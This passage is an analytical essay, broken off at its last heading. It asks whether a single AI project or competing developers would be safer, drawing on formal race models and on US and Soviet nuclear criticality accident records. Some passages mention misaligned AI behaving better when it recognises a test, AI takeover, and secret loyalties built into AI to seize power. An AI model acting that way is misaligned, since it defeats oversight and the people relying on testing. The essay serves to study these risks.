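# Do monopolies or competitors develop dangerous technology more safely? The historical record and its bearing on centralising AI

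## The case for a single AI project and what history is asked to show

Frontier AI developers are organisations that train AI systems among the most capable of the day. In the United States they are private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Centralisation means reducing the number of these organisations, in the extreme case to one project, usually under a government. Its supporters have various aims, including staying ahead of China, keeping so much power out of private hands, and making AI development safer. A company that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to cut its testing short, and they argue that a project without rivals would have less reason to do so.

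This is a claim about how organisations behave when they handle something dangerous, so evidence on it can also come from other technologies. Governments have built reactors and bombs in secret, sent astronauts into orbit on live television, and left passenger flying to competing airlines overseen by government inspectors. The safety records of these industries differ enormously, but the industries also differ in many other ways. A poor record in a state monopoly (where only one government body or its contractors may develop or operate a technology) could come from the monopoly, the secrecy around it, or the arms race it served.

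### Who wants a single project, and in what form

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, gave the idea of a single AI project its best-known form. The first recommendation in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, was a single secret programme under the US Army. The measures USCC spelled out were instead multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the Defense Department's top priority rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Neither measure would merge any companies, so the United States could race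 harder under this plan with as many competing developers as before.

A year later, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened with a different request, for a consolidated agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions. Some writers reject the comparison with the bomb altogether. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) argues that nuclear analogies have misdirected AI policy, and Coral's *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* prefers the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read human DNA, as a model.

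A blunter proposal is nationalisation, which the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for at the end of October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Many readers thought he wanted a bailout, so three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he clarified that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives it powers over private industry. Ackerman's argument is about sovereignty. He thinks a handful of oligarchs should not hold what he considers a weapon of mass destruction, and that reason would still apply even if a state laboratory had just as many accidents as a private one.

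Other politicians and executives have suggested only part-ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the government take half of each big AI company and put the shares into a sovereign wealth fund (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). The same week, President Trump told reporters that a partnership with the public "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By July, OpenAI had reportedly suggested giving the government a 5% stake in itself if the other leading developers did the same (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). None of these schemes would reduce the number of companies competing to develop AI.

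OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has mused about going further. Around the start of March 2026, he took questions on X while his company was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon, as Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) describes. Futurism quoted him as saying he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think this very likely on the current trajectory. The remark is a poor guide to policy because he was negotiating with that same government when he made it.

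Adam Thierer argues against nationalising AI in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing. He sees markets as a process of discovery, and argues that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches went ahead. He prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. He uses history to warn of dangers to competition, innovation, national competitiveness, speech and freedom, but not of accidents.

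*An international project to develop AGI* relies more openly on the safety argument than any other proposal. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and contains a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran the first commercial communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the semiconductor supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would ban large training runs outside the project unless it approved them, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and one or more companies would do the work under contract. At least a short monopoly is meant to provide "breathing space", because a developer with no close rival could slow down, perhaps for months at a time, while AI systems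 were improving fastest. The author holds this view only tentatively and has since grown more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem to the author more likely to get companies to solve the safety problem anyway.

None of these plans was close to adoption in 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judged in the middle of that year that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization", though softer forms were already under way. A June executive order had set up a voluntary channel for developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The article expected the government to seek more in stages, starting with mandatory reporting, then a say over some training runs and releases, then classified development in secure facilities. Seizure would become a serious option if those stages failed or a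 crisis struck, such as a Chinese breakthrough that alarmed Washington or regulators learning too late of a dangerous new model. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn did mention "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". According to the article, China has less need to seize its developers because the state can already steer them through procurement, standards and the supply of computing power.

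Other people alarmed about AI wanted different remedies. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported a demand by Representative Yassamin Ansari to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario that is nearly the reverse of a single project, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The market was also producing more laboratories. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count of 29 new research ventures in two years, though fewer than 35% had released a commercial product and probably few were near the frontier.

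### Two opposed arguments about safety

Racing here means giving up safety for speed because a rival might get there first. The racing argument for centralisation is that safety work takes time and money, and each developer fears that the others will not wait, so all of them do less of it than they would if they could agree to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that competition between developers could make safety harder to prioritise, as Singh reported. He asked for more coordination between companies and governments, which is a weaker remedy than a merger.

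One argument against centralisation is that rivals scrutinise one another. Competitors have the skill to find faults in one another's systems and a motive to publicise them. They may also publish safety research to look more responsible than other companies, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. A single project would lose the scrutiny and incentives that rivals provide. If it were also secret, it might lose scrutiny from outside inspectors and the press.

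Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the two arguments in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They accept that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but they doubt that the gain would be large. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also sometimes produces a race to the top, as in the scrutiny argument, though they do not claim to know whether this would outweigh the race to the bottom.

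The effect of centralising on the race with China is harder to predict, and Hadshar and Davidson discuss it at greater length. The incentive to hurry depends on the size of the lead, since a country far ahead can pause with less risk of being overtaken. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, so that going faster early on would allow a slowdown later, when AI passes human level and a pause would help most. But China might respond by centralising too, or by trying harder to steal the finished system, and a single project might also prove slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified its project by the need to beat China would also find it politically awkward to stop just before finishing, even with a comfortable lead.

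They find the arguments about theft similarly inconclusive. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more tempting target, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

Hadshar and Davidson find the net effect of centralising "very unclear", but their best guess is that it is probably bad because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor, would sit very close to the government, and would have little commercial need to sell its best systems. Few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had built secret loyalties into the AI. Hadshar and Davidson fear that a small group could use such a position to seize permanent control. Good rules might prevent that, but a project could drop a rule more easily than a company can escape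 its competitors.

Their tentative opposition is therefore weak evidence on whether a single project would have more accidents. They do not think centralising would much reduce the risk of AI taking control, but that conclusion rests on guesses about how China would react and how well governments could regulate several companies. They list ways they could be wrong, including that regulation of a new field might fail, in which case the racing argument would regain most of its force. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and a reader who puts it much higher might weigh the risks differently.

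They also think the gap between a well-run and a badly run single project is much wider than the gap between one project and several. If that is right, we can't get a clear answer from history about whether monopolies or competitors are safer without specifying which monopoly and which competitors.

### Accident risk and misalignment risk

Accident risk is the chance of unintended harm from developing or operating a technology, and every technology in the historical record carries it. For example, an engineer might give an AI system access to the wrong database, and the system might then delete the records while doing exactly what a customer asked. Misalignment risk is the chance of harm because an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

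Misalignment is, strictly speaking, a kind of accident, since the developer does not intend the harm. It deserves its own name because an AI system that pursued the wrong aims and could recognise a test might behave better while being tested, a problem that reactors and airliners do not have. Even without such concealment, testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain, as Singh points out, and researchers have no comprehensive way to guarantee how an advanced system will act in unfamiliar situations.

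The harm Hadshar and Davidson fear from racing is mostly AI takeover, which is a misalignment risk. The accident record of nuclear plants and airlines cannot be used to measure that risk, but it can show whether workers report faults, whether managers stop work when a deadline is close, and whether anyone outside learns of the problem in time to object. A developer would need the same habits to catch a misaligned system, though they might not be enough.

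### What "monopoly" and "competition" bundle together

At least four features travel under these two words.

The number of developers, their ownership, external scrutiny and rivalry with a foreign state are four separate factors. Under Sanders's plan, for example, the government would own half of each company, but there would still be several companies. External scrutiny means inspection, investigation or criticism by people the developer does not control, such as regulators, accident investigators, courts, the press and rivals. A country can merge all its developers without reducing its rivalry with a foreign state.

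The features influence one another. Rivals provide some of the scrutiny, so having fewer developers reduces it. Ownership can also weaken scrutiny. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a state with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, and proposes holding the shares in a fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The extreme case is self-regulation, in which the body that runs an activity also sets and enforces its safety rules.

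The table compares the main historical cases and today's AI developers on the four features. The entries are coarse, and some changed over the decades.

| Case | Number of developers or operators | Ownership | External scrutiny | Rivalry with a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear industry | One state apparatus; a single ministry ran the weapons work | State | Almost none; secret, with inspectors inside the state | Strong |
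| US weapons complex | One agency, with several contractor-run plants and competing design laboratories | State, with private contractors | Very little until the late 1980s; mostly secret self-regulation | Strong |
| US Navy reactors | One programme | State, with private contractors | Limited; the programme sets its own rules, and civilian experts advise on designs | Strong |
| NASA | One agency | State, with private contractors | Press, Congress and advisory panels, but no outside regulator of its launches | Strong in the 1960s, weaker later |
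| Aeroflot (the Soviet airline) | One | State | Little; one ministry ran and oversaw it, under a censored press | Weak |
| US airlines | Many, in competition | Private | Strong; regulator, independent investigators, courts and press | Weak |
| US nuclear utilities | Dozens, many with a local monopoly on customers | Mostly private | Strong; regulator, courts, press and industry reviewers | Weak |
| AI developers in 2026 | Several, with new entrants | Private; state stakes under discussion | Partial; voluntary government testing, press, courts and rivals | Strong, chiefly between the US and China |

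Some rows in the table are useful to compare. Aeroflot was a state monopoly that regulated itself without the pressure of an arms race, so it helps show the effects of monopoly and secrecy when there is little foreign rivalry. US airlines and US nuclear utilities have similar owners and inspectors, but airlines compete for the same passengers, while many utilities were monopolies. The weapons complex and the Navy's reactor programme have almost the same entries in the table. If their safety records differ much, something outside the four features must be the cause.

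AI developers already face foreign rivalry, as the military programmes did, and a national project would leave that rivalry in place or make it worse. Centralisation would reduce the number of developers to one and would probably change the ownership. Its effect on scrutiny depends on the design. Present arrangements are already improvised. Engadget reported that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models and later let it restore them, and an analyst in The Cairo Review found no settled answer to who has the authority to make such decisions. A secret national project would make AI more like the weapons complex in the table. The table has no example of an open project built during a race with another state and overseen by an outside inspector with the power to stop its work. NASA in the 1960s comes nearest, but no outside regulator had to approve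 its launches.

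## What formal models predict about the number of developers

A formal model can vary the number of developers while holding ownership, scrutiny and foreign rivalry fixed, which no historical comparison can do, but its results follow entirely from its assumptions. Most of the models below imply that a single developer is safer than several. They differ on whether two are better than five and on whether rivals should be able to see each other's progress.

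### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI, and later papers on AI races still cite and dispute it. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not affect this risk.

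A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. At μ = 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in skill by dropping all precautions.

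Suppose two teams compete and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects cancel at s = μ/(2e). With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

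With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. The risk rises with n because a team bears the consequences of its own carelessness only when it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals.

The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1 to compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

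| Teams | Enmity e | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column, and reducing enmity lowers it. Surprisingly, more information about capabilities also raises the risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the level of enmity. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore runs an 80% risk of disaster.

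Contrary to the general rule, more teams can be safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut their precautions in this setting, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as a special case, and they see encouraging groups to merge as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

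A lone team in this model would choose complete safety, because precautions only slow it down and it has no rivals. The model can't be used to judge whether a real monopoly would be careful, because it assumes that developers know exactly how safe their system is and neglect safety only to win the race.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave roughly as racing models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead, and unsafe choices were frequent even when the private risk was highest. Participants in a game risk very little, though, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size.

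### Newer models disagree about the numbers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, instead of choosing a safety level directly. As the number of firms rises, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher chance of catastrophe. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number they expect to lose but race anyway, because staying out would not protect them from a rival's catastrophe.

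The cutoff matters for a government that wants to fund developers as well as merge them. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI forward, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on which side of the cutoff the number of firms falls. When there are few firms, more resources can increase safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The researchers also see merit in a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, because private rivals would respond by becoming more cautious. Unlike a state monopoly, this project would compete with private firms.

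*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models developers who each decide how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make a technology stronger and more likely to win, but past some threshold, unknown in advance, it destroys everyone. Only the loosest restrictions chosen by any developer affect the risk. In this model, a single developer chooses tighter restrictions than competitors do. Risk is highest with two competitors, and adding more makes all of them more cautious.

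Being slightly more reckless improves a player's chance of winning by less when there are more players. With N players, the benefit is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. Each player's chance of the prize also falls as N grows, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe, but this potential loss falls more slowly if the prize is small compared with the harm.

If we put two and then three players into Polborn's equilibrium condition, two are worse than three only when the most reckless player sees a smaller difference between winning and losing than between losing and catastrophe. If it sees a larger difference, three are worse than two. The difference between winning and losing may well be the smaller one for a company, but that is less obvious for a government that thinks defeat would end its independence.

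*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Faster research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all of them. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which three companies at full speed get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. If a rule held all three labs to the pace that was best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

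Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and they depend heavily on guesses. If arriving early mattered half as much for winning the prize, the risk with three labs would fall to 49%, a bigger change than removing one lab would make. The model is more useful for explaining why labs race. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. A single lab has neither reason to race, but Gan's formula gives three labs under a common speed limit the same incentives as a single lab. On these assumptions, a monopoly is no safer than competitors who must obey the limit, so the case for merging the labs depends on whether anyone could enforce it.

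A voluntary limit is weaker than a mandatory one. Gan finds that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, and if the prize is small, a slight slowdown can even make them speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect competitors to slow down in response to a firm that can credibly commit to caution. Neither model shows how a firm could make such a commitment credible.

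### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information comes from a model of a race in which each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

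Fudenberg and Koh study two equilibria between two competing firms. In one, both race. In the other, the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Only the first exists when the danger is low, only the second exists when it is high, and either can occur in between. Two selfish firms can therefore restrain themselves without merging if the danger is large enough and both understand it.

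Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to maintain. If a firm's internal systems become visible only when it deploys them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from breaking the truce. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result. In the older model, a team that learns how close its rival is can respond only by cutting its precautions. In the newer model, it can also end its own restraint, and that prospect deters the other firm from breaking the truce.

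Gan studies a more extreme form of openness, in which labs publish every capability finding immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also inform foreign rivals, which Gan's model omits. Even so, the model shows that labs could lose the incentive to race without merging.

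### The number of draws

In the 2013 model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Another argument for fewer developers applies if they all finish their systems and any one of them could cause an irreversible disaster. People often compare this to drawing balls from an urn, a few of which are fatal.

Even without a race, more developers can mean more risk. If n developers each have an independent probability p of causing disaster, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For four developers at 2% each, this is about 7.8%. A single project would therefore be safer than the four as long as its own risk was below 7.8%, which is nearly four times the risk of each developer.

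The advantage of a single project depends heavily on the developers' failures being independent. Failures are correlated when several systems fail at once, or in the same way, because they share a flaw. If all four developers use the same faulty training method, and that method is the only source of danger, then either all four systems are dangerous or none is. The total risk is then 2%, the same as for a single project. If half of each developer's 2% risk comes from a common flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total is about 4.9%.

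Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that most of the leading language systems derive from a small set of foundation models, the large general models that other products adapt, so nearly all AI systems may inherit the same flaws. This similarity weakens the draws argument but strengthens the racing one. In the paper's economic model, two firms decide whether to deploy now or test first. If their technologies are similar, a firm whose own system is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too. The rival is then a serious competitor, so early deployment is worth more and premature deployment becomes more likely.

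The formula also counts developers when it should count risky steps. Four developers that each train one dangerous system take as many risky steps as a single project that trains four. A single project reduces that number only if it takes fewer risky steps than the developers it replaces would have taken in total. The formula also has no term for good outcomes, such as one developer discovering a reliable way to control its systems and sharing it with the rest.

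Racing and scrutiny also change p. If competition raises each developer's risk from 2% to 3%, the total risk from four developers rises from 7.8% to about 11.5%. If a merged project loses the rivals who would have found its faults, its risk might rise from 2% to 8%, slightly more than the original total for four developers. Nobody has a good estimate of either change.

Gan's baseline model leaves out the draws argument because it divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, regardless of their number. In a variant that gives each lab its own fixed amount of danger, labs can slow down as more join, but total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five.

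### Customers, courts and reputation

Economists studied monopoly and safety long before anyone modelled AI races. Michael Spence showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that a monopolist can supply too little quality or too much. It bases its decision to improve a product on how much the customer closest to leaving values the improvement, because that customer limits how far it can raise the price. The best choice for society depends on how much the average customer values the improvement.

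Suppose an AI company charges a hospital and a hobbyist the same price. The hospital would pay $50 a month more for a more reliable version, and the hobbyist, who is close to cancelling, would pay only $2 more. A company that wants to keep both can raise the price by only $2, so it rejects any improvement that costs more than $2 a month per customer, although the two value it at $26 on average. If the hobbyist cared more about reliability than the hospital did, the company might spend too much on it. We can't tell from Spence's argument whether a monopolist will spend too much or too little on reliability without knowing its customers.

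Spence's argument covers only the safety that customers notice and pay for, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. In principle, courts could make a developer pay for that harm. Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why the threat of a lawsuit is too weak when a firm could not afford the damages. Consider a company worth $1 billion with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most the $1 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 million. It would refuse to spend $50 million to remove the danger completely, even though doing so would leave society $950 million better off in expectation.

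Merging four such companies would put $4 billion at stake and raise the expected loss to $40 million, still too little to justify the precaution. The increase is a small point in favour of larger developers. A government could pay far more than any company, but the officials who choose the precautions would not pay personally, and governments can restrict lawsuits against themselves.

Choi and colleagues apply a similar idea to a monopolist that bears only part of the harm from an unsafe system. It deploys at the best time for society only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. For example, if the monopolist pays $1 in damages for every $5 that society loses, it must also earn $1 in profit for every $5 that it and its customers gain together. If it earns $1 for every $2 they gain, it deploys too early even without a rival.

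Concern for reputation can deter some carelessness that courts can't. When the public can't tell firms apart, an accident at one of them damages the reputation of all. The careless firm then bears only part of the damage, which weakens its motive to be careful, but the others gain a motive to police it, as American nuclear utilities did when they began inspecting one another's plants. A monopolist bears all the damage itself, if the public finds out about the accident.

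### Secrecy, small accidents and foreign rivals

None of these models includes a developer that hides its accidents. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can conceal their progress for a while, but a disaster is visible to both and ends the game. In the model by Choi and colleagues, deployment shows the whole market whether a system is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it without further harm. Competition can even produce too little deployment in this model, because each firm would like the other to test the technology by deploying it. A monopolist has no rival to wait for, but if it worked in secret, nobody outside would learn from its tests.

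The models also include little about how developers learn that something is wrong. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows only with time and research spending, so a near miss adds nothing to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety directly, and no manager misjudges it or overrules an engineer. Self-regulation poses no special problem under these assumptions. Real organisations do make these mistakes, and an outside inspector is valuable mainly because the people inside may be wrong about their own safety.

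The most important omission for an American AI project is the foreign rival, since merging the American companies would leave China in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* helps a little with this case. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the risk depends on the product of enmity and the number of teams. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese company have an enmity of 0.5, and a merger leaves two national projects with an enmity of 1. At μ = 1, the merger lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If everyone's capability is public, the risk stays close to 67%. The doubled enmity is only an assumption, though it fits Forethought's worry about provoking China.

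Polborn's model is less encouraging. When the prize is modest, its worst case is two competitors, which is what a merger on each side would produce. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, two secret national projects would find it harder to maintain mutual restraint than two that could observe each other.

Models built for states also rely on simplifications. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to AGI as a contest between two identical players, meant to represent the United States and China, who learn about safety at the same fixed rate whatever they spend on it. Its stated limitations include leaving out private companies and smaller states, which may also be in the race.

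Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and they warn the United States against provoking it. If they are right, the number of racing states would depend partly on what the United States did, whereas every model here fixes the number of players before the game begins.

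## Accident counts and rates in nuclear plants, spaceflight and air travel

The formal models mostly assume that developers know how safe they are. Accident records include the mistakes of people who wrongly thought they were safe, but we can use them only where somebody recorded the accidents and we know how much dangerous work each organisation did. Nuclear processing offers the closest comparison between two countries. The United States and the Soviet Union purified the same materials for the same kinds of weapon in the same decades, and in both countries the state owned nearly all the plants that had accidents.

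### Criticality accidents in two weapons complexes

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. Plants that make bomb material or reactor fuel often dissolve uranium or plutonium in acid, and a chain reaction needs much less of either in solution than as solid metal. In a tall, narrow column, so many neutrons escape that the reaction dies out, but the same liquid in a wide tank can start a chain reaction. The burst of radiation may kill anyone within about a metre but usually leaves the tank undamaged.

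McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, collected every criticality accident they could find up to 1999. Three of the six authors were American, and three came from the Russian institute that oversees the Russian plants on the list. They count 22 accidents in processing plants, which killed nine people, and another 38 in research reactors and experiments, where people bring material close to a chain reaction on purpose. The table gives the years of the 22 plant accidents, with deaths in brackets.

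| Period | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–59 | 1953, 1957 (1), 1958 (3) | 1958, 1958 (1), 1959 | None |
| 1960–69 | 1960, 1961, 1962, 1963, 1963, 1965, 1965, 1968 (1) | 1961, 1962, 1964 (1) | None |
| 1970–79 | 1978 | 1978 | Britain 1970 |
| 1980–89 | None | None | None |
| 1990–99 | 1997 | None | Japan 1999 (2) |
| Total | 13 accidents, 5 deaths | 7 accidents, 2 deaths | 2 accidents, 2 deaths |

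Accidents seem to have risen and fallen in much the same way in the United States and the Soviet Union. In roughly the first decade of work, when quantities were small, neither country had a reported accident. Production then grew quickly. American plants had six accidents between June 1958 and July 1964, and Soviet plants had nine between April 1957 and December 1965. Since then the United States has had one more, and the Soviet Union and Russia have had three more.

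McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that accidental chain reactions fell from about one a year in each country to one a decade. They point to managers' new spending on specialists in preventing such accidents, vessels with safer shapes, and experiments to measure how much material would start a chain reaction. Before their first accident, Soviet plants used wide vessels almost everywhere because these maximised production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of these vessels. A secret state monopoly could evidently learn from its accidents, though those up to the end of 1968 killed five workers.

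The improvement has lasted. The NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a short paper from the American Nuclear Society, dates the last American criticality accident to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. It also credits shared safety standards, stricter hazard assessments and closer oversight for the improvement.

Private companies owned the plant in only two of the 22 accidents. One of the two plants was United Nuclear's at Wood River Junction in Rhode Island, which recovered uranium from scrap. Workers had improvised a quicker way to clean contaminated solvent, using a wide tank meant for something else. In July 1964 one of them apparently mistook a bottle of concentrated uranium solution for the solvent and poured it into the tank, and he died 49 hours later.

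The other was JCO's plant at Tokaimura in Japan. In September 1999, three workers dissolved uranium in steel buckets and poured nearly seven batches into one wide vessel, because it was easier to empty than the approved columns. Each batch was within the limit, but together they were enough for a chain reaction, and two of the workers died. Outside regulators oversaw both plants but did not prevent either accident. No regulator had visited Wood River Junction in the 131 days between its start-up and the accident, and JCO's licence agreement stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event.

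These two accidents killed three people, while the 20 at state plants killed six. The difference is weak evidence about private ownership, because the list leaves out private plants that ran for years without an accident, and three of the American state accidents happened behind heavy shielding that protected the workers. Both kinds of plant faced pressure to work fast. McLaughlin and colleagues think company pressure to work more efficiently probably contributed to the JCO accident, but they also note that most of the accidents happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when high production seemed all-important.

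### How disclosure changed the list

Before the 1990s, Western specialists could count only the accidents that governments had made public. *Safety Experience*, a chapter of an earlier American nuclear safety guide, describes eight accidents in processing plants, seven American and one British, which killed two people in total. It refers readers to an American review for a "complete listing" of criticality accidents before 1990. That review included none of the 12 Soviet plant accidents, all of which had happened by then.

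That review had one Soviet entry, a reactor accident dated "1953 or 1954". McLaughlin and colleagues deleted it after concluding that the original reference was to some other source of radiation exposure. In 1990, the published numbers showed eight plant accidents in the West and none in the Soviet Union. In fact, the Soviet Union had had at least 12 and the United States seven.

The Soviet cases became known through conversations between specialists. In August 1997 the US Department of Energy ran a safety course for Russian regulators, and the American organisers asked their hosts about the history of criticality accidents in Russia, which had just had two. Vargo (1999) wrote up the talk and discussion from notes in *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia*. He lists 14 accidents and warns that there were probably more. In the United States, 21 of the 29 accidents between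 1946 and 1966 had happened in research on critical masses, but the Russians had mentioned only one research accident, from 1997.

His suspicion was right. A year later, McLaughlin and colleagues listed six Russian accidents in research reactors and experiments, including one in 1968 that killed two people at the weapons laboratory then called Chelyabinsk-70. They worked from original Russian notes and from the memories of people who had been there. One Mayak specialist, Gennadiy Starodubtsev, answered questions in Los Alamos on two separate evenings after full days of other work, and accepted only a meal each time. (Mayak, in the Urals, produced plutonium for Soviet weapons and had seven of the 13 Russian plant accidents.)

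Details learned this way can be wrong. Vargo reasoned from the radiation dose that the chief operator in the 1953 accident at Mayak must have died within a week. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the operator lost both legs but lived for another 35 years.

Some accidents almost went unrecorded. The two operators in 1953 had no training in criticality, did not realise what had made their solution foam, and reported nothing. Their managers found out only because one operator fell ill two days later. At the Siberian Chemical Combine in 1961, an alarm went off and the staff left the building. When a survey with portable instruments found normal radiation levels, they decided the alarm had been false. They restarted the process three hours later, and a second burst gave the operator a dose of about 200 rads, enough to cause radiation sickness. If they had not restarted it, the first burst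 might have been logged as a false alarm.

The American government, by contrast, published accounts of accidents at its own weapons plants. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents* (1971) describes 26 occasions between 1943 and 1970 when a chain reaction at one of its sites got out of control, killing six people in total. The count leaves out plants that the commission licensed but did not run, so it excludes the death at Wood River Junction. Still, the commission kept its weapons designs secret while publishing these accounts, which shows that a government can disclose accidents without disclosing designs.

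### Twelve accidents against seven

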